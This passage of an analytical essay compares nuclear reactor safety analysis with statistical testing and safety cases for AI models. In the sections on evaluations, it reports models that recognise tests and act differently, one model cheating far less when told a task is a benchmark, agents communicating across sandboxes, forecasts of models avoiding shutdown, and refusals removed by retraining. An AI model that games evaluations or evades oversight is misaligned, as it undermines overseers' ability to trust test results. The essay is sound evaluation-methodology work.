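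These past errors are a better basis than guesswork for choosing a reserve, but they include only the errors that someone has found. The reserve would also need a rule against using it to raise reactor power. Even then, it would protect only the quantity to which it applied. Pessimism is therefore useful against an unknown that makes a known danger worse, but it protects poorly against a different kind of danger.

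### Approving the process instead of the model

US plant owners need the NRC's approval for most changes to a calculation method described in their plant's safety report. They can make a change without approval if the new results are "conservative or essentially the same", or if the NRC has already approved the new method for that purpose. The NRC adopted this test in 1999 to keep control of the margins on which it had based its licenses.

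Section 50.221, another part of the July 2026 package, would let an owner instead set up a program of verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. Verification checks that software solves its equations correctly, and validation checks its results against experiments. Once the NRC had approved the program for a particular method, the owner could change that method without further review if the new version met the program's criteria. The more a wrong result could affect safety, the more thorough the checks would have to be.

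The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards says the option applies to models of low or medium risk. Whether it would apply to a code that sets a plant's loss-of-coolant limits would therefore depend on how owners and the agency rated that code. The committee also wanted the draft guide to explain that "modeling and simulation" covers more than accident codes, such as risk assessments and structural calculations.

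The NRC argues that the current rule discourages owners from adopting better tools, because each improvement can require a license amendment. It notes that the US Food and Drug Administration issued guidance on model credibility in 2023 and that the aviation industry is developing a standard. The argument has some force, because case-by-case approval did not prevent the error in fuel conductivity, and a slow review can keep a known error in use.

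But the new approach would remove an outside check on individual changes. The owner's staff would have to find discrepancies like those NRC reviewers noticed in Framatome's program in 2002. BEMUSE showed that experienced teams can reach very different results with the same general method, so the NRC would need to examine how a program works in practice as well as its written procedures.

The NRC and its advisory committee disagree most about advanced reactors. The NRC expects the option to be particularly useful for them, because developers could start with limited data and update their models as the reactors operate. The committee thinks the option will probably attract established manufacturers, which have long operating experience and many test results, but may be difficult for developers that have neither. It found that the draft guidance largely focused on existing plants and suggested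 broadening it to cover the safety margins and defense in depth of new designs.

The committee's doubt is well founded for the first reactors of a new type, because a new coolant or fuel may behave in ways that no existing test covers. Operating data will help with normal conditions, but safe operation produces little data about severe accidents. Until better data exist, these designs will need larger allowances, more experiments or barriers that do not depend on the code.

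Some of the data may come from demonstration reactors under a separate rule. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reports that applicants can now support a commercial license with analyses and test data from demonstration reactors run under the Departments of Energy and War. The NRC will still evaluate the safety of each commercial project independently. If the commercial reactor is larger than the demonstration reactor, the developer must also show that the results apply at the larger size.

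## What a small number of AI test runs can show

The arithmetic behind the 59-run rule works for any system whose runs either pass or fail, including an AI model. In an evaluation before release, a developer gives a language model hundreds or thousands of test prompts or tasks and counts how often it does something harmful, such as explaining how to make a chemical weapon. If no run fails, the developer can put an upper bound on the failure rate, but only under conditions that AI tests often do not meet.

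### From clean runs to daily failures

The table gives the bounds from Wilks's formula when no run fails. Its last column applies each bound to a model that people use a million times a day.

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate, with 95% confidence | Failures a day that the bound still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5% | 50,000 |
| 299 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
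| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 100 |
| About 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, so the last column is not a prediction. But a model that fails once in 1,000 uses, or 1,000 times a day at a million uses a day, has a 37% chance of getting through a 1,000-run test without a failure. A million uses a day is also a low figure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) states that deployed models process billions of queries daily, while evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands.

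An AI evaluation usually samples ordinary uses, which happen far more often than large pipe breaks, so the 95/95 standard would be much too weak a test for serious harms.

Unlike the temperature from a reactor run, a pass-or-fail score for an AI run also does not show how close the model came to failing. The person or program that checks the outputs can miss failures, too. If they miss half, 299 runs with no detected failures support an upper bound of 2% on the failure rate, not 1%.

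### What software engineers found in 1993

Engineers met the same problem when they began to rely on computers to fly aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, the first failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

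Finding and fixing bugs does not shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli used data from six experimental programs, in which each successive bug tended to appear less often than the one before. For one program, they estimated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from probability theory. If an observer has no earlier evidence about a program and sees it run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is

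R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The program therefore has an even chance of running for the same length of time again without failing. If we count uses instead of hours, a model that has completed 1,000 test runs without a failure has an even chance of completing its next 1,000 uses without one. Its chance of getting through a day of a million uses without a failure is only about 0.1%.

Software can also pass a difficult test and fail an easier one. Engineers can rely on a beam that holds ten tons to hold five, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that software fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events, not when some measurable stress becomes too high.

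Butler and Finelli found an exception to these limits for systems that receive inputs rarely but that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough for their one-in-a-billion target. Language models partly fit this exception, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once and 30,000 short prompts are affordable, but tasks that take an AI agent hours are much more expensive. Butler and Finelli also warned that checking an answer can take longer than producing it.

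Thirty thousand runs without a failure correspond to a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini report that guidelines for the UK nuclear industry never assumed a lower probability than this for safety-critical software. UK plants had to use separate, redundant safety mechanisms to reach higher reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes a similar position in the international standard IEC 61508, which recommends statistical testing but recognizes that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

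### Combining a few tests with earlier evidence

An assessor who already has good reasons to trust a system needs fewer tests. Conservative Bayesian inference lets the assessor use those reasons without assuming more than the evidence supports. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than an ambitious goal ε. The method then uses whichever probability distribution consistent with that belief gives the least favorable answer.

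Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied it to self-driving cars. If the assessor starts with confidence θ in the goal and sees n runs without a failure, the confidence that the failure rate is below a required bound p is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

The formula assumes the worst case, in which a system that meets the goal only just meets it, and a system that misses the goal has a failure rate at the required bound, where testing is least likely to expose it.

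Suppose the assessor wants 95% confidence that self-driving cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. The classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million, but one who starts with only 10% confidence needs 476 million. For an AI model that must fail in no more than 0.1% of runs, with a goal of 0.001%, the same formula gives 755 runs without a failure for the confident assessor and 5,191 for the doubtful one, compared with 2,995 in the classical calculation.

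The saving depends on a justified starting belief. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest that this belief could come from a simple backup system, separate from the machine learning, that engineers can verify by ordinary methods. A developer's record gives weaker support. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, if all n earlier products met a target and nothing else is known, the next one has a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of meeting it. After five models that met the target, the chance for the sixth is 6/7, or about 86%. This assumes that the new model resembles the old ones, which is doubtful if it is much more capable.

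One failure can also remove most of the benefit. For a stricter bound of about four deaths per billion miles, the confident assessor needs about 186 million miles if nobody dies. Zhao and colleagues calculate that one death raises this to 3.9 billion miles. The increase is so large because the method allows for the possibility that cars meeting the goal would almost never kill anyone. In that case, a death strongly suggests that these cars do not meet it.

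*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines another way that conservative use of data can go wrong. A car's safety monitor can fail by braking needlessly or by missing a danger. If the records don't distinguish between these failures, an assessor who tries to use them cautiously can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. An AI developer who tests a safety filter should likewise count the harmless requests it blocked separately from the harmful ones it let through.

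### The real system under artificial conditions

Unlike reactor analysts, AI developers can test the actual system people will use. This removes an important source of model-form error, but the test still models the world through its prompts, its simulated tools and files, and the person or program that plays the user. If these differ from real use, every run will differ from real use in the same way.

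Suppose a model fails in 2% of conversations lasting more than an hour and never in shorter ones. Long conversations make up 1% of the test but 20% of real use. The failure rate is then 0.02% in the test and 0.4% in use. A test of 3,000 runs has a 55% chance of showing no failures, in which case the developer would report an upper bound of 0.1%, a quarter of the true rate in use. If the test contained no long conversations, adding more runs would never reveal the problem.

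Littlewood and Strigini said that any prediction requires representative test cases. They also said that nobody knew how to use tests in one environment to calculate a program's reliability in another. A developer can make tests more like real use by sampling prompts from past use, with users' privacy protected, but past use does not include what people will try with a new model's new abilities.

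In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI compared how AI agents behave in evaluations and in real use when they meet a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six models behaved safely less often in the evaluations than in comparable real use, so the tests were pessimistic for these models, which the researchers had not expected. The result is reassuring about those tests, but nobody designed them to be pessimistic, so the same may not be true of another test or the next model.

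### Models that suspect a test

A reactor code gives the same answer whether or not a regulator is watching. A language model may recognize a test and behave differently. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. (An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend.)

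A model that considers whether it is being tested does not necessarily behave differently. Hsu and Arnesen found no significant change when they told agents only that they were in an evaluation. When they also told the agents what the evaluation was testing, performance rose substantially if the description was correct and fell substantially if it was wrong. The models that most often stated a wrong purpose also had the largest gaps between tests and real use.

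*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports contrary evidence from another model. Its tentative experiment used a task that tempted models to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, but a test that had the same effect would understate cheating about fivefold.

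Anthropic looked for the effect with tools that read Mythos 5.2's internal activity. It reported that in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behavior audit, the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes the company's report for including almost nothing about whether the model then behaved better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the test results for the effect.

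A developer can still work out how bad the problem could be. If a model suspects a test in 96% of 299 clean runs, only about 12 runs show how it behaves without suspicion. Twelve clean runs support an upper bound of 22% on the failure rate, compared with 1% for all 299. The 22% bound is necessary only if suspicion changes the model's behavior and real users rarely make it suspicious, but the developer needs evidence on both points before relying on the 1% bound.

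Such evidence can come from the model's behavior outside the test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed evaluations with monitoring during training and deployment, simulated deployment, and audits in which people or programs try to provoke bad behavior.

### Attackers do not choose at random

A failure bound applies to prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts, but an attacker searches for the prompt most likely to cause a failure. Suppose that a certain form of words always defeats a model's safeguards but appears in only one of every 10 million ordinary prompts. A random test of 30,000 prompts would have a 99.7% chance of missing it. Once an attacker found and published it, anyone could use it to make the model fail every time.

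Attackers can also succeed by repeating a prompt that usually fails, because language models normally choose their words partly at random. Just as 299 clean runs give a developer 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, 299 attempts with a prompt that works 1% of the time give an attacker a 95% chance of at least one success. A developer who wants to limit misuse therefore has to test what a determined person can achieve with many attempts.

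### Runs that are not independent

Many AI evaluations repeat each scenario several times. If a developer runs 30 scenarios 100 times each and sees no failures, treating all 3,000 runs as independent gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. But if the scenario alone determines whether the model fails, the test contains only 30 independent results, and the bound is 9.5%. Most real cases lie in between, so the developer should report both bounds and, where possible, add scenarios instead of repetitions.

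Runs can also influence one another directly. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes about 1,200 AI agents that communicated despite working in separate sandboxes.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lists other reasons why failures may cluster. Inputs that cause failures may arrive one after another, a first failure may corrupt the program's internal state, or conditions may become steadily harder. Similarly, an AI agent may make an early mistake and build on it for the rest of a task, so evaluators should count the whole task as one run, however many steps it has.

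Salako and Zhao extended conservative Bayesian inference to allow for doubt about whether test runs are independent. They found that an assessor who starts with too little confidence in the system can eventually become less confident as runs without failure accumulate. In some cases, a perfect record supports less confidence than a record with a few failures. This is because a perfect record could mean either that the system is reliable or that the runs are so alike that they keep repeating the same success. A few isolated failures make the second explanation less likely.

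### Retesting and updates

As with reactor codes, repeating a test until it passes weakens the result. AI developers can also do this by testing the many versions of a model that training produces. Suppose 20 versions all fail slightly more than 1% of the time. Each has about a 5% chance of passing a 299-run test, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. If the developer releases a version that passes and reports only its result, the stated 95% confidence is wrong.

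If developers train a model on the prompts it failed and then retest it on the same prompts, the results mainly show whether it has learned those prompts. They need new prompts to find out whether the underlying fault is gone. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do. The only way they saw to gain confidence in a repair was to run the repaired program for a long time without failures.

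After an update, the weight of the old evidence depends on how sure the assessor is that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculated this weight for a car whose first version had driven 69 million miles without a death, which was enough to satisfy the confident assessor in the earlier example.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
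| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

With 80% confidence, the new version needs more than twice as many miles as the first. The assessor had strong reason to believe that the first version met its goal, but knows only that the second is probably no worse. The same calculation applies when an unchanged car moves to another city.

AI models often change after testing, and so do the instructions, tools and filters around them. After a small change to one filter, 99% confidence that the system is no worse may be justified. Such confidence is harder to justify after further training, because training can alter a model's responses to prompts unrelated to the change.

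### Forecasting failures that the test did not contain

Jones and colleagues tried to predict rare failures without running millions of tests. They estimated each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds with the unwanted behavior, instead of recording a pass or fail. A query that the model refuses may still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, which gives the developer something like the distance to the limit in a reactor run.

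The forecast uses the most dangerous queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. For large n, Jones and colleagues assume that

−ln Q(n) ≈ A n⁻ᶜ,

where A and c are constants. They chose this form because extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples, predicts it for many distributions. They fit the constants to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend the line.

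In an invented example, the one-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the one-in-1,000 query has a probability of one in 10,000. The exponent falls from 6 to 4, and the formula multiplies it by the same two-thirds for each further tenfold increase in queries. It predicts about 0.2% for the one-in-10,000 query and 1.7% for the one-in-100,000 query, although no query in the test had a probability close to either.

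To test the forecasts, the team took 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances and had a model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions for each one. For four Anthropic models, they then used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the most dangerous ones.

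The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, which is more than the 72% suggests, so some were badly wrong. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, because this is quick to calculate. In a smaller experiment with complete answers, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether at least one query would succeed more than half the time.

The team also forecast how often models would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy themselves elsewhere. They varied the instructions that gave the model a role, such as sales or medical assistant. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 5 percentage points on average. However, the models were answering multiple-choice questions and might act differently in a real task.

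Small risks can add up over many queries, even if no single query is dangerous. If each of a million daily queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the developer should expect about ten such answers a day. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk, and their forecasts were typically off by a factor of 20.

The forecast gives a weaker guarantee than a zero-failure bound, which holds for any kind of failure as long as the runs are independent and representative. The forecast also requires the dangerous tail to follow the fitted line, and it has no confidence level. If a model fails only when a prompt contains a secret phrase, ordinary queries may not reveal the failure, just as CSAU's fitted surface could miss a sudden jump in temperature. Jones and colleagues also assumed that test and real queries come from the same source and that attackers do not adapt. Their largest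 forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test, far less than the millionfold or greater increase from a thousand queries to billions.

### Newer ways to estimate rare failures

Several papers in 2026 tried to measure rare failures with fewer runs instead of extrapolating to them. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that tracks answers as the model writes them. Suppose one answer in 1,000 begins by agreeing to a harmful request, and one in 1,000 of those goes on to give useful instructions. Ordinary sampling would find one failure in a million answers. The method uses the model's internal activity to identify openings that may lead to failure, generates more continuations from them, and gives each continuation less weight so that the estimated failure rate stays correct. In tests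 on small and large models, it was more efficient and reliable than ordinary sampling.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks a rare event into stages. A one-in-a-million failure might consist of six stages, with a one-in-ten chance of passing each. A developer could estimate all six chances with 1,000 runs per stage, or 6,000 in total. If the developer instead did 6,000 ordinary runs, there would be a 99.4% chance of seeing no failure. The staged method works only if the developer has a score that rises as the model gets closer to failing. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) and *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) address the same estimation problem.

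Comparing such methods requires deciding which errors matter most. An underestimate can hide a real danger, while an overestimate causes false alarms and wastes testing effort. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* therefore proposes a scoring rule with an adjustable penalty, so a developer can count an underestimate as worse than an equally large overestimate.

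## Worst-case assumptions and realistic estimates in AI safety cases

A safety case is a developer's argument, with evidence, that a model is safe enough to release. Test runs supply part of the evidence, but the developer also has to make assumptions about how skilled an attacker would be and how much harm a failure would do. As in reactor analysis, the developer can make these assumptions pessimistic or try to make them realistic.

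### A worst-case study before release

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a language model with open weights, which anyone can download and retrain. Retraining can remove a model's refusals, so tests of the released version would show little about what an attacker could do with it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to make the larger gpt-oss model as dangerous as they could.

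The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical experts and millions of dollars' worth of computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They played this attacker themselves, using OpenAI's training tools. Rewarding the model for answering harmful requests cut its refusals to almost zero. To improve its biology skills, they trained it to search the web and to find errors they had planted in laboratory instructions. They also trained it on 264 competition puzzles to make it better at hacking.

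OpenAI compared the retrained model with o3, a closed model it had already judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It scored below o3 on the hacking puzzles, and both models failed every attack on simulated networks unless they received hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model had not reached High in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

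As in a conservative reactor analysis, the reasoning is that if the strongest plausible attacker cannot reach the limit, weaker ones cannot either. This holds only if OpenAI did at least as well as a real attacker would. Wallace and colleagues say it may not have, because their training data were limited and included no unknown flaws in real software, their tools were simple, and they did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. More test runs would not fix any of these problems. OpenAI also cannot recall the weights, so future attackers can apply better methods to the same model.

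Wallace and colleagues also examined how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. On most biology tests, another open model already matched or nearly matched the released version. They acknowledge a weakness in this argument from marginal risk, which is that a series of small steps can add up to a dangerous level. If each of five releases is 10% more capable than the one before, none is a big advance, but the last is 61% more capable than the starting point.

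Company policies in 2026 differ on how to treat marginal risk, the risk a company adds to what already exists. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google considers the abilities of other public models when deciding whether a risk of misuse is acceptable. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even where it adds little to them, and its board must approve a decision that relies heavily on marginal risk.

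### Buffers below the dangerous level

Developers test models at intervals, so they need a warning before a model becomes dangerous. Google sets "alert thresholds" to flag a model that might reach a critical capability level before the next full assessment. As a hypothetical example, suppose the dangerous level is a test score of 80, scores rise by 5 points a month and assessments are four months apart. The alert threshold should then be 60. If scores rise twice as fast, it should be 40, so setting an adequate buffer depends on forecasting progress accurately.

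When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google may raise the threshold if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level. That can be sensible when a test is too easy, but it also resembles a plant owner using up safety margin. Google says that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

Anthropic's original policy required a fixed buffer of a factor of six in scale. The company dropped this requirement in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was not advanced enough to predict the right size with confidence. Anthropic (2026) also reports that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish the buffer.

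Results from a simulated attack on a company network show how quickly a safety buffer can disappear. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) lists how many of the attack's 32 steps successive models completed. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, averaged 11 steps, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 16. Neither ever finished the attack. Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, averaged 22 steps and finished in six of ten runs. The rising average gave some warning of this, which an evaluator who counted only finished attacks would have missed.

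A developer can also act before it is sure that a model has crossed a threshold, which puts the burden on showing that the model is still below it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, not only at release, once a model reaches the "Critical" level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, announced that the company "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra.

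### Estimating the harm itself

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate the damage that attackers with AI would do. For each of nine kinds of cyberattack, they multiplied the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success.

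For ransomware attacks on smaller companies, nine security experts estimated how these factors would change as AI models solved harder benchmark tasks. Each expert gave a best guess and the lowest and highest plausible values, and said how confident they were that the true value lay between those two. The experts then discussed their answers and estimated again. A computer drew random values from one expert's ranges at a time and multiplied them to produce a distribution of annual damage. The nine risk models together needed thousands of estimates, so the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts and supply the rest.

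In the models, the AI of 2025 raised expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. It lowered expected damage in the other two, partly because the simulated experts predicted that clumsy AI tools could slow down skilled attackers. The simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which can lower an average by itself. If an attack costs $1 million nine times in ten and $100 million the tenth time, the average is $10.9 million. Replacing this with a range of $1 million to $3 million cuts the average to about $2 million, even though the attackers are just as capable.

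For the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimates of the added risk could be more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'. Murray and colleagues call the simulated experts "more conservative" because their estimates are lower, whereas a reactor engineer would call the higher estimates conservative. The team advises against basing decisions on its exact figures and hopes that publishing them will help experts find where they disagree.

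The method resembles BEPU, except that its ranges come from opinion instead of experiments. The BEMUSE teams also disagreed widely, but they could compare their results with a measured temperature, whereas nobody has measured how much damage AI adds to ransomware attacks.

### Should there be a numerical limit?

Other industries set numerical limits on risk. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines whether AI should have such limits too.

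The best argument for a risk limit is that setting it in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterward that whatever risk it found is acceptable. A limit in deaths or dollars also lets people compare dangers as different as hacking and biological weapons. Murray and colleagues add that without an estimate of the risk, nobody can tell how much a safeguard reduces it.

Current AI safety policies set few numerical limits against which a risk estimate could be compared. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) objects that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" are not quantitative enough for consistent enforcement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework a score of 10% for quantified risk tolerance. That framework defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not give a number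 for the acceptable probability of such harm.

The main argument against numerical limits is that the estimates are unreliable. There have been few incidents to learn from, and companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about attackers. A company that must stay below a number also has a reason to produce a low estimate, and the uncertainty makes a low estimate easy to justify. Capability thresholds have a similar problem, since companies choose the tests and interpret the results. But outsiders can repeat a capability test more easily than they can check an estimate of how many criminals will use a model.

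As a compromise, Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company or regulator decide how much risk is acceptable, use a risk model to find the capability level at which an AI model would exceed it, and then rely mainly on capability tests. Risk estimates could be used more directly as they improve.

Anterola and colleagues developed this idea in July 2026. They estimated the extra harm from cyberattacks and proposed a shared rule that would require stronger safeguards for any model that can finish the 32-step network attack within a fixed computing budget. By their central estimate, keeping the extra harm below $1 billion a year would require safeguards that cut attackers' access to about 1.5% of what they would have under public release. That implies about $67 billion a year in extra harm under public release. They chose many of the inputs themselves, as illustrations, and found too little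 evidence to support any estimate for biological weapons.

They also tried to prevent one lucky run from setting off the trigger, by requiring the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the interval they chose, a single success puts the lower end above zero and still sets off the trigger. A model that succeeds 5% of the time therefore has a 40% chance of setting off the trigger in 10 runs and a 95% chance in 59. They do require evaluators to fix the number of runs in advance.

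Their trigger does not depend on the harm estimate, and they say they would keep it even if the dollar figures changed. Errors in the estimate therefore don't affect it, but the acceptable level of harm also doesn't determine the threshold, as Koessler and colleagues had proposed it should.

Anthropic took another approach in the version of its policy that took effect in July 2026. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that small groups will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not quantify "significantly", acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as good evidence, and would like third parties to judge the arguments. It also says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. The original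 policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place.

### How far the reactor analogy holds

Reactor analysts agreed on peak cladding temperature as the main result to calculate, but AI developers have no equivalent. Anterola and colleagues found that OpenAI defined its cyber thresholds by what a model can do, Google defined its thresholds by the extra harm the model would cause, and Anthropic had no cyber threshold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that a threshold should be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict.

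The laws of heat transfer also stay the same, whereas attackers and defenders adapt to each other and to new AI models. Murray and colleagues warn that cybercrime data more than a year old may be out of date.

For some assumptions, it is clear which direction is pessimistic. More training, better tools and more computing usually make a model more capable, so strong efforts to bring out its abilities are conservative in much the same way as assuming extra decay heat. But capability may have no maximum. In the 32-step attack, performance rose with the computing budget and showed no sign of leveling off, so evaluators have to choose a budget. Other assumptions can be pessimistic in one way and optimistic in another. For example, an attacker who tries hundreds of times is more likely to succeed but also more likely to be caught.

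Nuclear and AI safety analysis differ most in validation. The LOFT experiments let engineers compare a calculated accident with a real one on a smaller scale. Tests on a simulated network can show whether a model can carry out an attack, but not how often criminals would succeed against real companies. Records of actual attacks can help estimate that rate, though victims often keep quiet and attackers rarely report their failures. No comparable experiment is possible for a biological attack. The nuclear analogy is therefore much more useful for measuring what a model can do than for estimating the resulting harm.

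### One release, assessed three ways

In a hypothetical case, a developer wants to offer the public a model that criminals might use to break into small companies' networks. A regulator allows at most $200 million a year in extra damage. The developer retrains a copy of the model to remove its refusals and has the copy attack a test network 60 times. Six of the attacks succeed.

The extra damage is the product of the five factors in the table. The pessimistic values are 95th percentiles, except for the test result, which is the upper bound at 95% confidence.

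| Factor | Best estimate | Pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted attacks a year with the model | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Success rate on the test network, without filters | 10% | 19% |
| Success on real networks, relative to the test network | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Share of attempts that get past the developer's filters | 5% | 25% |
| Damage per successful attack | $0.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Extra damage a year | $10 million | $3.4 billion |

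**As Appendix K would treat it.** The regulator prescribes pessimistic values, and the result of $3.4 billion is 17 times the limit. If the rule treats the filters as Appendix K treats bypass water, and gives no credit for them, the result is about $14 billion. The developer can then pass only by showing that the unfiltered model almost never succeeds. The highest acceptable success rate is

$200 million / (60,000 × 0.8 × $1.5 million) ≈ 0.28%,

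and it takes 1,077 independent runs without a success to show this with 95% confidence. Sixty runs are enough to reject this model. They could not have cleared it, because even 60 runs without a success would only have shown that the rate was below about 5%.

Under BEPU, the analyst samples all five factors. If they are independent and log-normal, the 95th percentile of the extra damage is about $150 million, so the model passes. The average is about $39 million, almost four times the best estimate in the table, because a few very bad combinations pull it up. Sixty runs are plenty for this analysis. Even if the developer knew the success rate on the test network exactly, the 95th percentile would fall only to about $139 million, because most of the uncertainty comes from the filters and from how real networks compare with the test network.

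The result depends heavily on the five factors being independent. If they all rise and fall together, the 95th percentile is $3.4 billion, the same as with every value at its worst. Some connection is likely, since a published trick for getting past the filters would also attract more attackers. More runs on the test network can't show how strong that connection is.

**In a hybrid analysis**, the regulator fixes pessimistic values for the three factors that the developer cannot test: the number of attempts, the difficulty of real networks and the damage per attack. The limit is again 0.28%, but it now applies to the model with its filters in place. The best estimate of the combined rate is 10% × 5% = 0.5%, which is above the limit, so the model fails.

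The developer can fix this by improving the filters. If the filters let through 0.5% of attempts instead of 5%, the combined rate falls to 0.05%, and there is about a 58% chance that none of the 1,077 test attacks will succeed. Under the Appendix K rule, the developer would get no credit for the same improvement. The hybrid follows the compromise that Koessler and colleagues proposed, because the acceptable harm determines what the test has to show. It still requires testers who are as good at defeating filters as real attackers.

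All three versions leave out harm by any route the analyst did not include. For example, criminals might use the model to break into one software supplier and reach thousands of its customers at once.
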